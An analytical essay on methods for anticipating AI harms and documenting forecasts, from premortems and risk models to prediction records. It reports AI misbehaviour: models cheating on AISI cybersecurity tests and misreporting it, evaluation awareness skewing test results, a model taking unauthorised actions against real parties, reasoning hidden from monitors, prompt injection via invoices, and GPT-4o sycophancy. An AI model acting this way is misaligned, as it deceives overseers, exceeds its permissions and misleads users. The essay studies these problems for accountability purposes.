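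Many companies use checklists of known harms instead. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) objects that checklists leave little room for harms that appear only once people use a system. The researchers used two surveys to find out what laypeople want done about ten harms of generative AI in the news. People in the first survey read a short story about a harm and suggested who should act and how. People in the second rated the suggestions. The researchers ended up with 228 suggestions, about 23 for each harm.

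The researchers, rather than the crowd, made the final choice of which harms to include. They ranked the candidates by earlier ratings, counting severity twice as heavily as plausibility. A policy expert among them then replaced three of the top ten with harms that seemed easier for policy to influence. This was sensible for a study of remedies, but a developer that chose which harms to study this way could end up with only the ones it knew how to fix.

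Developers can find possible harms with less effort by looking at past incidents. In CASMI's *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm*, the computer scientist Kristian Hammond recommends searching databases of AI incidents for similar products, and then changing assumptions about the business. If Facebook charged a subscription, for example, it would have no need to keep people on the site all day, which suggests that the risk of addiction comes from its business model. Hammond admits that these techniques won't reveal every harm, but he wants to take away the excuse that nobody saw the harm coming.

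### Premortems and hazard analysis

A team can also question its own plan with a premortem, in which a facilitator asks the team to imagine that the project has already failed. Everyone spends two minutes writing down reasons for the failure, then they take turns reading one out until there are no new ones. A premortem at Developer B might have taken half an hour, and a colleague who had once worked in accounts could have mentioned fake invoices.

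Premortems are good at revealing problems that involve people as well as technology. In predictive policing, where software tells officers where to patrol, four things contributed to harm: officers recorded data badly, some data was deliberately manipulated, some came from police forces with a history of discrimination, and officers didn't know what to do with the software's output. Premortems and similar exercises on comparable systems have uncovered problems of this kind. But this is weak evidence, because it is easy to find matches once one knows what went wrong. It also doesn't show how many serious problems the same teams missed, or how many of the problems they worried about never occurred.

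Safety engineers work more systematically, going through a system's actions one at a time and asking what would happen if each were missing, wrong, too early, too late or repeated. For the invoice agent, this would quickly reveal double payments and missed deadlines. It would reveal fraud only if someone asked why an action might be wrong and considered that a criminal might cause the error deliberately.

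Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) reviewed research on futures studies, safety engineering and the governance of new technology in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*. They write that computer scientists tend to consider a narrow range of harms from technical errors and overlook effects on society. They mainly recommend planning an exercise to anticipate harms before starting it, especially deciding who will take part, so that a team without the expertise to see social harms can bring in people who have it.

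### Tracing one harm step by step

A developer can get a numerical estimate from the kind of risk model the EU Code requires by giving each step a probability and multiplying the probabilities. For example, Developer A could have reached its 2% from the following figures, which are invented for illustration.

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|
| A fraudster sends a customer an invoice with hidden instructions | 80% |
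| The agent obeys and prepares a payment | 50% |
| An employee confirms the new payee | 40% |
| The bank fails to stop or recover the payment | 25% |
| The loss is substantial despite the payment cap | 50% |

The product is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.02, or 2%. Without the confirmation rule and the cap, the probabilities for the employee and the size of the loss would both rise to 100%, and the total would be 10%, the figure for Developer B. The two safeguards together therefore cut the estimate from 10% to 2%. A can check some of the probabilities behind this estimate. Its staff can attack the agent to measure how often it obeys hidden instructions, but they can only guess how many fraudsters will try.

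The estimate multiplies the figures for each step, so an error in one of them changes the result by the same proportion. If busy employees confirm 80% of new payees instead of 40%, the risk doubles to 4%. Small errors also compound when they are all in the same direction. If every true value is a fifth higher than the figure in the table, the risk is about 5%.

The steps also affect one another. Employees might confirm 40% of unfamiliar payees in general, but a fraudster clever enough to fool the agent may also have invented a convincing supplier name. If employees confirm 90% of such payees, the risk is 4.5%. The table also covers only one attack. If three fraudsters are certain to try and each has an independent 2.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 7%.

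A missing path to harm is harder to notice in a risk model than a wrong number. Suppose a fraudster can use hidden instructions to change the bank details of a supplier the customer already pays. No new payee appears, so the confirmation rule isn't triggered. If that route carries a 3% risk, the total is about 5%, and checking the original five figures more carefully would not reveal the mistake. Developers therefore need imagination and testing to find the paths a risk model should include.

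### What a test before release can show

A test before release is a sample of what the system will do later. Suppose A improves its agent and sends it 1,000 invoices with hidden instructions, and the agent obeys none of the instructions. A can then be about 95% confident that the agent would obey fewer than three in every 1,000 such invoices. If A's customers later receive 100,000 of these invoices, the agent could obey nearly 300. This estimate holds only if real fraudsters write the same kinds of instructions as A's staff did.

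Red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system, partly overcomes the problem of small samples because testers look for the worst cases instead of waiting for them to turn up. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less, and how much depends on how hard the testers tried. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, has measured that effort. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, though every system they tested was still vulnerable. A developer that gave its red team one afternoon might have found the weakness in the older model but missed the one in the newer model.

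Tests can also mislead developers about what a model can do. AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). They looked up answers online, worked around network restrictions or probed the software that ran the test. A model that copies an answer looks more capable than it is, so its developer may overestimate the danger from its cybersecurity skills and overlook its tendency to break rules. When testers asked about the cheating, the models admitted it and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its monitor may miss cases.

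### When the model suspects a test

Predicting a model's behaviour in real use from tests also assumes that it behaves the same way in both. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it may be in a test, has made that assumption harder to defend. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December 2026 findings.

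Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 5% of tasks it classifies as real and 0.1% of those it classifies as possible tests. If it classifies 960 of 1,000 test runs as possible tests, the testers will see about three failures, one from those runs and two from the other 40. They will estimate a failure rate of 0.3%, when the rate in real use is 5%, about 17 times higher. Running more tests of the same kind would make the testers more confident in their estimate without correcting it.

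The 96% doesn't show that suspicion changed what Mythos 5.2 did, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as usual. Anthropic has a more direct measure, in which an investigator examines the model's internal states and an AI judge rates whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) reports that the judge found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates whether the effect makes the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results for it.

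A model's belief that a situation isn't real can make its behaviour better or worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a recreation of the test in a simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise, and this belief seems to have made its behaviour worse.

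That belief does not fully explain the attacks, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think it is in a simulation. Good behaviour is less trustworthy, because a model that refuses to attack may have done so only because it thought it was being tested.

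Testers have been able to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested in the reasoning it writes down before it acts, but this is becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. For instance, 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote down no working when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing anything down can also suspect a test without leaving any sign of it in its written reasoning.

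### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Even if a model behaves the same in tests and in use, small tests will miss some rare failures, because developers test thousands of queries and users send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate the risk of failures that never occur in the test.

A model's replies to the same query vary. A model that refuses a query on one attempt might give a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, *p*. They can estimate it by sending the same query many times or, for one particular reply, calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each word. Queries that get safe replies are therefore still informative, because some are much more likely than others to produce a harmful one.

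They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, suggests that the highest scores should follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then near the top

log S(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*,

where *a* is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The score that one query in *n* exceeds is then

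Q(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*,

and the matching probability is exp(−exp(−Q(*n*))).

Suppose, for example, that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a *p* of at least *e*^−16 (about one in nine million) and one in 1,000 has a *p* of at least *e*^−8 (about one in 3,000). The exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold. If the line holds, it will halve again with each further tenfold increase, so the worst of 10,000 queries should have a *p* of about *e*^−4, or 2%, and the worst of 100,000 about *e*^−2, or 14%. A developer that only counted harmful replies in its test would almost certainly have seen none.

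Many small risks can also add up, even when no single query is especially dangerous. The chance of at least one harmful reply to *n* queries is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*), where *pᵢ* is the chance of a harmful reply to query *i*. For a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance, this is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings, including tests of only 100 queries, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. Underestimates give false reassurance, and the method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical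 method. The method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown, although a model's answers may not match what it does when it acts freely.

A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is impressive for an event nobody has seen, but it is coarse for judging a developer. The risks at Developers A and B differ by a factor of five, so such a forecast might not show which risk is higher.

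The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the later ones. This assumption fails when criminals learn from failed attempts, when customers find new uses for a product, or when the model can tell test queries from real ones (evaluation awareness). Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, which should also make the test harder for a model to recognise. They didn't check the forecasts against billions of queries, because generating that many would cost too much.

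### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that such forecasts of the highest risk were too low for all eleven models they tested. The risk they measured was the chance that a model's reply to a real user message marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word.

One cause is a rare kind of query that the test misses. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the messages were specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 messages would contain an average of 0.14 attacks, so usually none, while a deployment of 891 messages would contain about three. When the test contains no attacks, the line the researchers fit describes only the ordinary messages. A better formula would not solve this if the ordinary messages carry little information about the attacks.

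Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries at random into a small "test" and a large "deployment", forecast the highest deployment risks from the test, and adjust the model to make the forecast more accurate. This training can make a model more predictable by making it consistently bad. When they trained the password model with a fixed split and no safeguard against this, the forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method prevents this by using only adjustments that would lower a query's risk.

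With that restriction, forecastability training cut the squared forecast error in the password game by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training aimed only at stopping leaks. Both kinds of training made leaks far rarer. In a simple simulated world where an agent had to reach a goal and avoid traps, forecastability training cut the error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for better performance. It did better than ordinary training there only when the researchers also corrected the forecasts statistically, which brought the factors to 52 for forecastability training and 26 for ordinary training.

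The model's abilities suffered little in these two settings. The agent in the simulated world performed 27% better on its original tasks. The password model's behaviour on ordinary messages changed over a hundred times less than under the leak-prevention training, but this was measured at the first word the model generated, which only opens its private reasoning. When reasoning was switched off, so that the first word began the actual reply, the difference was only about twofold.

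In the first attempts on the real toxic messages, the models' replies collapsed under both kinds of training because the researchers had placed the penalty that preserves normal behaviour at the wrong point in the output. With a gentler version, the models answered normally again, but the forecast error fell by a factor of only 3.2. The error fell for 33 of 40 sets of messages that the training hadn't used.

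The largest models in these training experiments had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. A model may also learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum looked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each of the original and trained versions of the largest model they checked. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none. A developer using the method on a product would need similar checks that it did not use in training.

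### Harms that no single reply causes

All the methods that use numbers need a clear event to count, such as a leaked password or a stolen payment, but many social harms don't have one. Katzman and colleagues imagine that the US Department of Veterans Affairs gives veterans a chatbot to talk to while they wait for a counsellor. Among other harms, veterans may come to depend on it and stop seeing counsellors, and officials may point to its popularity as a reason to cut in-person services. The table shows how the methods might perform on this example.

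| Method | Would probably find | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stories written by veterans | Loneliness and dependence on the chatbot | How many veterans these would affect |
| Premortem or hazard analysis | A crisis message at night that reaches nobody | Budget decisions that officials make years later |
| Risk model | How likely a missed crisis message is to end in a death | Any path to harm that nobody listed |
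| Red teaming | Dangerous advice that a determined user can extract | The effect of months of kind, sensible replies |
| Extrapolation from tests | A dangerous reply to one query in a million | Any harm that doesn't come from a particular reply |

Red teams and statistical forecasts both fail here because they judge outputs one at a time. The method of Jones and colleagues requires someone to label each reply as harmful or harmless, but every reply to a dependent veteran might be harmless on its own. Similarly, a recommendation algorithm can gradually divide public opinion through suggestions that are each reasonable.

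In the chatbot study by Kieslich and colleagues, about a quarter of the stories written by ordinary people described damage to society, such as mass unemployment or the spread of misinformation. The researchers recommend that others measure how common and serious these imagined harms turn out to be. The developer of the veterans' chatbot could turn a story about dependence into a forecast, for instance that 10% fewer users will attend their first counselling appointment, and test it by comparing users with veterans who are waiting without the app. Harm to public debate is much harder to forecast and measure, because people who never use a system still live among those who do, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

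## What minimum standards of method and documentation could be required?

If a rule requires developers to anticipate harm but sets no standard for doing it well, they can comply by writing almost anything. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, had this problem in 2020, when it made authors add a statement to their papers about the wider impact of their work.

Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, read the impact statements in 35 papers that were already online. Authors commonly considered only their own technical contribution. Some wrote that their work was theoretical and so had little impact to discuss. Others took harm to mean war or mass disaster, relied on the conscience of future engineers to prevent misuse, or used the space to advertise their method. One team was sure that a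 failure would confuse engineers but not harm society. In one of the better statements, a team warned that people who label data by hand could lose income.

The sample was small, and Boyarskaya and colleagues list themes without counting them, so their paper doesn't show how common each fault was. Theorists also know less about how their work will eventually be used than a company with a product to sell does. But other people do find new uses for that work. Researchers first built general tools for detecting sentiment in text to assess product reviews, and others later used them to predict suicidal intent.

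In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist. Authors say whether their paper discusses possible negative effects on society, and they may answer no if they explain why. A reviewer can check that answer in seconds but learns little from it about how hard the authors looked for such effects. Boyarskaya and colleagues had already warned that even well-researched checklists tend to be too general and can narrow the range of harms people imagine.

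### Quality criteria from futures research

Futures researchers, who study possible futures for governments and companies, have argued for decades about the quality of their work because they can't check most of their claims until the date arrives. Some have proposed six criteria for judging a finished study before then. The criteria apply to the study's whole set of possible futures, called a futures map, rather than to any single scenario.

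| A futures map is better if | An outsider could check | This remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| it covers more of the futures that might matter | how many kinds of harm are on the list | whether two entries are really different |
| it includes the most important ones | whether harms from past incidents are missing | which unfamiliar harms matter most |
| it takes account of all kinds of relevant facts | whether it omits published incidents or test results | which faint warning signs deserve attention |
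| it explains those facts with as few scenarios as possible | the number of scenarios | whether merging two of them lost anything |
| many kinds of users can understand it | whether sample readers can explain it | how much simplification is acceptable |
| its main customers understand it and benefit | whether it changed any decision | whether the decision was better |

The criteria conflict, since the first favours more scenarios and the fourth favours fewer. The researchers who proposed them acknowledge that no study can be excellent on all six. They would call one study better than another only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If one developer lists forty possible harms in no order and another analyses the five it considers most serious, neither study is better under this rule. A regulator could therefore use the criteria to find faults, but often not to rank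 companies.

Relevance is a more problematic criterion. In futures research, a scenario is relevant if it helps the customer make choices. The sixth criterion even allows a study that only the customer can understand, which may suit a firm that wants to keep its plans from competitors. If the customer is the developer, harm to other people may count as irrelevant. A standard for holding developers accountable would have to count the people the product could hurt as customers too.

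A network of futures researchers in German-speaking countries has written a longer set of 18 standards, available in English as *Standards of Futures Research. Guidelines for Practice and Evaluation*. The standards fall into three groups.

- Six follow from studying the future. Researchers should treat their pictures of the future as constructions, keep possible, probable and preferable futures apart, open their reasoning to challenge, design the study around the interests of those who will act on it, combine several disciplines, and bring in people from outside science.
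- Seven follow from the claim to be scientific. They concern explicit aims and conditions, transparency, a basis in theory, suitable methods, conceptual quality, scientific relevance and a code of conduct.
- Five follow from the wish to be useful. They concern practical relevance, knowledge of the audience, clear communication, possible lines of action and good project management.

An outsider with the documents could check whether a developer stated its aims, kept predictions apart from hopes, wrote down its reasoning and involved people from other fields. Judging whether the theory was sound or the method suitable takes an expert, and two experts may disagree. The standards also don't require probabilities. Many futures researchers would rather call a scenario plausible than give it a probability, partly because any one detailed scenario is very unlikely to come true exactly as written.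 That is reasonable for someone exploring the energy market of 2050, but not for a developer deciding whether to release a product next month.

### What companies have promised in writing

Some developers have already published commitments about method. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies issued safety frameworks for catastrophic risks. An evaluation of these frameworks, mostly in their 2025 versions, scored them from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

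Risk identification makes up a quarter of the total score. Within it, coverage of known risks and risk modelling count for 40% each, and the search for unknown risks counts for 20%. A company scores well on risk modelling if it publishes its risk models, uses a defined method such as an event tree, ranks the results by likelihood and severity, and has outsiders check them.

| Company | Overall | Risk identification | Risk modelling | Search for unknown risks |
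|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 29% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 18% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 15% | 7% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 41% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 13% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 5% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 11% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 31% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 14% | 7% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 4% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 4% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 9% | 0% |

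The last column is the most worrying for foresight. Companies promise to watch for two to four kinds of danger that are already widely discussed, and almost none promises to look for others before release. OpenAI, at least, had thought of doing so. In an early version of its framework, it included a workstream for finding new categories of risk and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete. Meta and xAI did best on risk modelling because they published concrete scenarios. For instance, xAI set out five steps by which someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon. No company published a probability for any of its risk models.

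The overall score is a poor guide to foresight, however. Ranking risk models by likelihood and severity makes up 0.6% of the total. It is 15% of the methodology score, which is 40% of risk modelling, which is 40% of risk identification, which is 25% of the total. Cohere came last overall but had the highest score on this criterion, 75%, because it rates different harms from low to very high.

A score for a written commitment also can't show whether the company keeps it. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report. A company that promised outside audits would score well even if it hired auditors who knew little. Excellent methods would also earn a low score if the company kept them private and published only a short document. Scoring also takes judgement, and the evaluators had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

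The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, uses different criteria. For risk assessment, it gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D-, and the other four companies an F. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers relied largely on public evidence, and four of the nine companies didn't answer the institute's survey. Some of the low grades may therefore reflect a lack of information as much as bad practice. Mistral, which came last, said the index didn't suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The institute also campaigns for strong action on AI risk, so it isn't a neutral judge. Still, its full report, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, repeats the common criticism that companies' frameworks,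 though fuller than before, sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

### A candidate minimum

The following list combines material from these sources and from the nuclear and aviation cases in *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025). No regulator or standards body has adopted the whole list, although the EU Code already calls for scenarios and risk estimates from its signatories.

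| Element | What the developer would have to do | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and time horizon | Name the version, the people it may affect (including people who never use it) and the period each forecast covers | Futures research standards on aims and conditions; Boyarskaya and colleagues on who may suffer harm |
| Search for unknown harms | Search without a fixed list before release, and record the time, access and expertise of the searchers | The evaluation of safety frameworks |
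| Outside participants | Consult affected people and experts on the setting, both when designing the system and when choosing safeguards | Boyarskaya and colleagues; futures research standards |
| Probabilities with reasons | Give a probability and a severity for each serious path to harm, and explain them | The evaluation of safety frameworks; futures research standards on open reasoning |
| Recorded dissent | Write down objections in the objector's own words, with management's reply | An inference from the Fukushima case in Kierans and colleagues |
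| Conditions for revising | State in advance which findings would reopen the assessment | Kierans and colleagues on pausing to assess unexpected abilities |
| Later review | Set a date for comparing the forecasts with events | An extension of the practice in futures research of reassessing plans when their period ends |

The case for recording dissent comes from Japan. Juraku and Sugawara, cited by Kierans and colleagues, found that the way Japan governed nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'". Critical safety problems persisted even though people followed the formal procedures. A company can overlook an objection much more easily if nobody writes it down. The research doesn't show that a written record would have prevented the disaster, since people can ignore documents too. But anyone who ignored a written objection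 would later have had to explain why.

The search for unknown harms needs the most detail, because a company could otherwise count a single meeting as a search. A sensible test in the framework evaluation is that the developer should say how much time and access the searchers had, what they were experts in, and why that was enough for the product. For the invoice agent, two security engineers and a bookkeeper with a week and a working copy might be plenty. A general-purpose model would need many more people, and the developer would have to state which kinds of use it had not explored.

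A minimum like this might influence courts before any legislature adopts it. Judges decide what is reasonable partly by looking at published standards, even voluntary ones, and the case of the tugs without radios showed that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. NIST, the American standards agency, suggests in its voluntary risk framework that developers prepare a plan for halting a system that poses unacceptable risk. On this basis, Kierans and colleagues conclude that many AI companies already seem to be breaching a duty of care because they have published no such plan. That goes too far, because a court might treat the suggestion as only one piece of evidence, and a victim would still have to show that the missing plan led to the injury. The argument is stronger for companies that publicly promised to follow the framework.

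### The prediction record

The developer would put all this in a prediction record, a dated document that states before release which harms it expects, how likely they are and why. The wording of each forecast matters a great deal. Developer A's 2% estimate, for example, referred to the loss of "a substantial sum". If a customer loses $8,000, A can say that the sum wasn't substantial, and its critics can say that it was. A usable entry would leave less room for argument:

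| Field | Developer A's entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Event | At least one customer loses more than $10,000, after any recovery by the bank, because the agent obeyed instructions hidden in an invoice |
| Period | Twelve months from release |
| Probability | 2%, with the payment cap and the confirmation rule in place |
| Reasons | Five-step risk model; results of attacks on the agent |
| Weakest assumption | Employees will confirm only 40% of fraudulent payees |
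| Dissent | One tester estimates 5%, because busy employees approve almost anything |
| Reopen if | An attack succeeds without adding a new payee |
| Review | Thirteen months after release |

A rule from aviation could connect such entries to the rest of the work. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires developers to document the software throughout its life and make it traceable, so that an auditor can follow a requirement through to the code and the tests. In a prediction record, each forecast would point to the test behind it, and each serious forecast would also point to a safeguard. An auditor could then find a harm that nobody tested for, or a safeguard that nobody can explain. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is limited. Aircraft software has a specified job, while an AI model may acquire abilities that nobody specified, which can't be traced to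 a written requirement. The record therefore also needs an account of the open-ended search.

Staff should write the record before the company decides whether to release the product, because afterwards they know which answer management wants. Kierans and colleagues would start much earlier, with a document written before training that states the abilities the developer intends and the risks it sees. A developer could write a first version then, add to it when tests produce unexpected results, and close it a fixed time before the release decision, perhaps two weeks. Even if the first version turns out to be wrong, it lets readers see which dangers the company expected and which it discovered only by testing.

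Later edits would make the record unreliable, and a company has a strong incentive to make them. Google DeepMind's framework shows how easily a precise statement can become vague. One version of its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research gave the example of doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024. The next version referred only to "historical rates". The company may have had good reasons for the change, and anyone can compare the two versions because both are public, but outsiders could not do the same with an internal forecast.

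A cryptographic hash can show whether a document has been changed, without revealing its contents. The hash is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and in practice nobody can work out the text from the string. The developer publishes the string on the day it closes the record. If a dispute arises two years later, a regulator runs the same program on the document the developer hands over and checks that the strings match.

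Developer B could get around this protection by writing one record that puts the risk of fraud at 1% and another that puts it at 30%, publishing both hashes, and later producing whichever record looks wiser. A public register that accepts one numbered record per release would prevent this, and B would have to add corrections as new dated entries without deleting the old ones. Depositing the full text with a regulator would be safer still, because a company could otherwise lose an embarrassing record and accept the penalty for bad filing. A hash can prove that the text existed when the hash was published, but not that the staff believed what they wrote.

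The regulator would receive the full record, but the company could withhold much of it from the public, including the wording of a successful attack, the details of a weapon, the names of customers and the identity of a tester who objected. The public would still need to see the kinds of harm the company considered, the probabilities it assigned and the periods they covered, a description of who took part, and the results of the later review. Some entries, such as a forecast that reveals an unrepaired weakness, could be published after a delay. Software companies usually do this with flaws, keeping them secret long enough to repair them.

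Keeping a document from the public doesn't protect a company in court, where a plaintiff's lawyer may be able to demand all of it. Ramakrishnan raised the same problem about safety tests. Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic, citing interviews in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that thorough governance records can reduce a nuclear operator's liability. But an operator that documents good management is in a different position from a developer that has written "30% chance of serious fraud" and released the product anyway. A legal duty to keep the record would help more than reassurance about liability, because B could no longer gain an advantage over A by writing nothing down.

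### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update in 2025 shows what a record might have changed. On 25 April the company released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's account, published the following week, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

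OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no pre-release evaluation for it. Managers weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update, a decision OpenAI later called wrong.

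The minimum standard would have helped most with the missing test. OpenAI already knew about the risk, so it would have had to list it, give a probability and point to the evidence. An entry might have read, "The update will endorse users' false or harmful beliefs more often than the current version, 25%, because people tend to reward agreement." The field for the supporting test would have been empty, so somebody would have had to run a test or justify in writing not having one. The test could have been as simple as giving both versions the same few hundred messages from people with bad ideas.

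The field for recording dissent would probably have helped less. "It feels slightly off" is hard to act on, and a manager could have replied that users liked the change. Still, requiring management to answer each objection might have led someone to ask the testers what felt off. OpenAI drew a similar lesson, saying it would let qualitative concerns block future releases even when the numbers looked good.

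It is easy to design the perfect form in hindsight. In early April, sycophancy would have been one entry among dozens, and a developer in a hurry might have written "5%, no test needed" next to it. But that would have been a definite forecast, and within a week everyone would have known it was poor. Instead, outsiders have only the company's account of what its testers said, written after the failure. The account is candid and unflattering, but nobody can compare it with a document from before the release.

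The case also shows that a duty limited to new models would miss a lot. OpenAI was updating a model that was almost a year old, and had already made several major updates to its personality and helpfulness. A full record for every small change would be excessive, but developers could reasonably be required to add a short supplement to the existing record whenever they change what the training rewards, open the model to a new group of users, or give it a new power to act.

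### Would developers just tick the boxes?

The Fukushima case supports recording dissent, but it is also evidence against relying on paperwork, because Japan's operators had plenty of procedures. A standard can even make matters worse if people stop looking for risks once they have filled in the form. AI adds another difficulty because methods for managing its risks are still unsettled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and that new safety practices for frontier models often conflict with established risk management. A regulator that fixed today's methods in law might oblige companies to keep using them after better ones appeared.

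Safety framework scores could be gamed in this way. A company that adopted the best passage from its rivals on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The evaluators see this as a sign that improvement is feasible, and it may be, but a competent lawyer could do the copying in a week without anyone looking for new dangers.

The candidate minimum is less exposed to this because it fixes the questions but lets the developer list the harms and choose the method. Some of its elements are easier to fake than others, though. A company can fake outside participation by inviting two friendly professors and recording their approval, and it can simply write "no dissent" in the record. A probability for a well-defined event is harder to fake because it may publicly turn out to be badly wrong, but a company could fill its record with safe forecasts about trivial harms. A regulator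 could counter that by requiring probabilities for a few events of its own choosing. OpenAI's staff might not have chosen to forecast sycophancy in April 2025, but they could have given a probability if asked.

The standard would also need an expiry date, perhaps two years, after which the regulator would have to renew or change it. Companies could use a different method before then if they explained why it was at least as good. This would keep the rules from becoming fixed, but it would lead to more arguments about what counts as equivalent. Psychologists have run experiments on whether rules about process improve people's judgement at all.

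The remaining difficulty is cost, which falls hardest on small firms. Kierans and colleagues concede that documentation may slow early development, but argue that aviation's rules eventually helped the industry by making its legal position more predictable. Aircraft makers sell a few expensive products and can spread the cost, while a company like Developer B may have six employees and release a new version every month. For B, a proportionate record might be three pages covering a half-hour premortem with a bookkeeper, a few days of attacks on the agent, and five forecasts with reasons.

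## Can the quality of foresight be measured?

Probability estimates can be tested by comparing a large set of them with what happened, and weather forecasters and bank regulators have relied on this for decades. Critics of accountability for foresight can object that nobody could verify it, because a single loss, like the one that Developer A's customer suffered, is very little evidence of whether A's 2% estimate was good. Testing many estimates together avoids this problem, but it is hard to do for AI because developers make few predictions that anyone can check, and the harms that matter most are rare.

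### Scoring a probability

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is a common way to mark a probability forecast. The forecaster gives a probability to every possible outcome. Afterwards, an outcome counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, and the score is the sum of the squared differences:

Brier score = (*f*₁ − *o*₁)² + (*f*₂ − *o*₂)² + …

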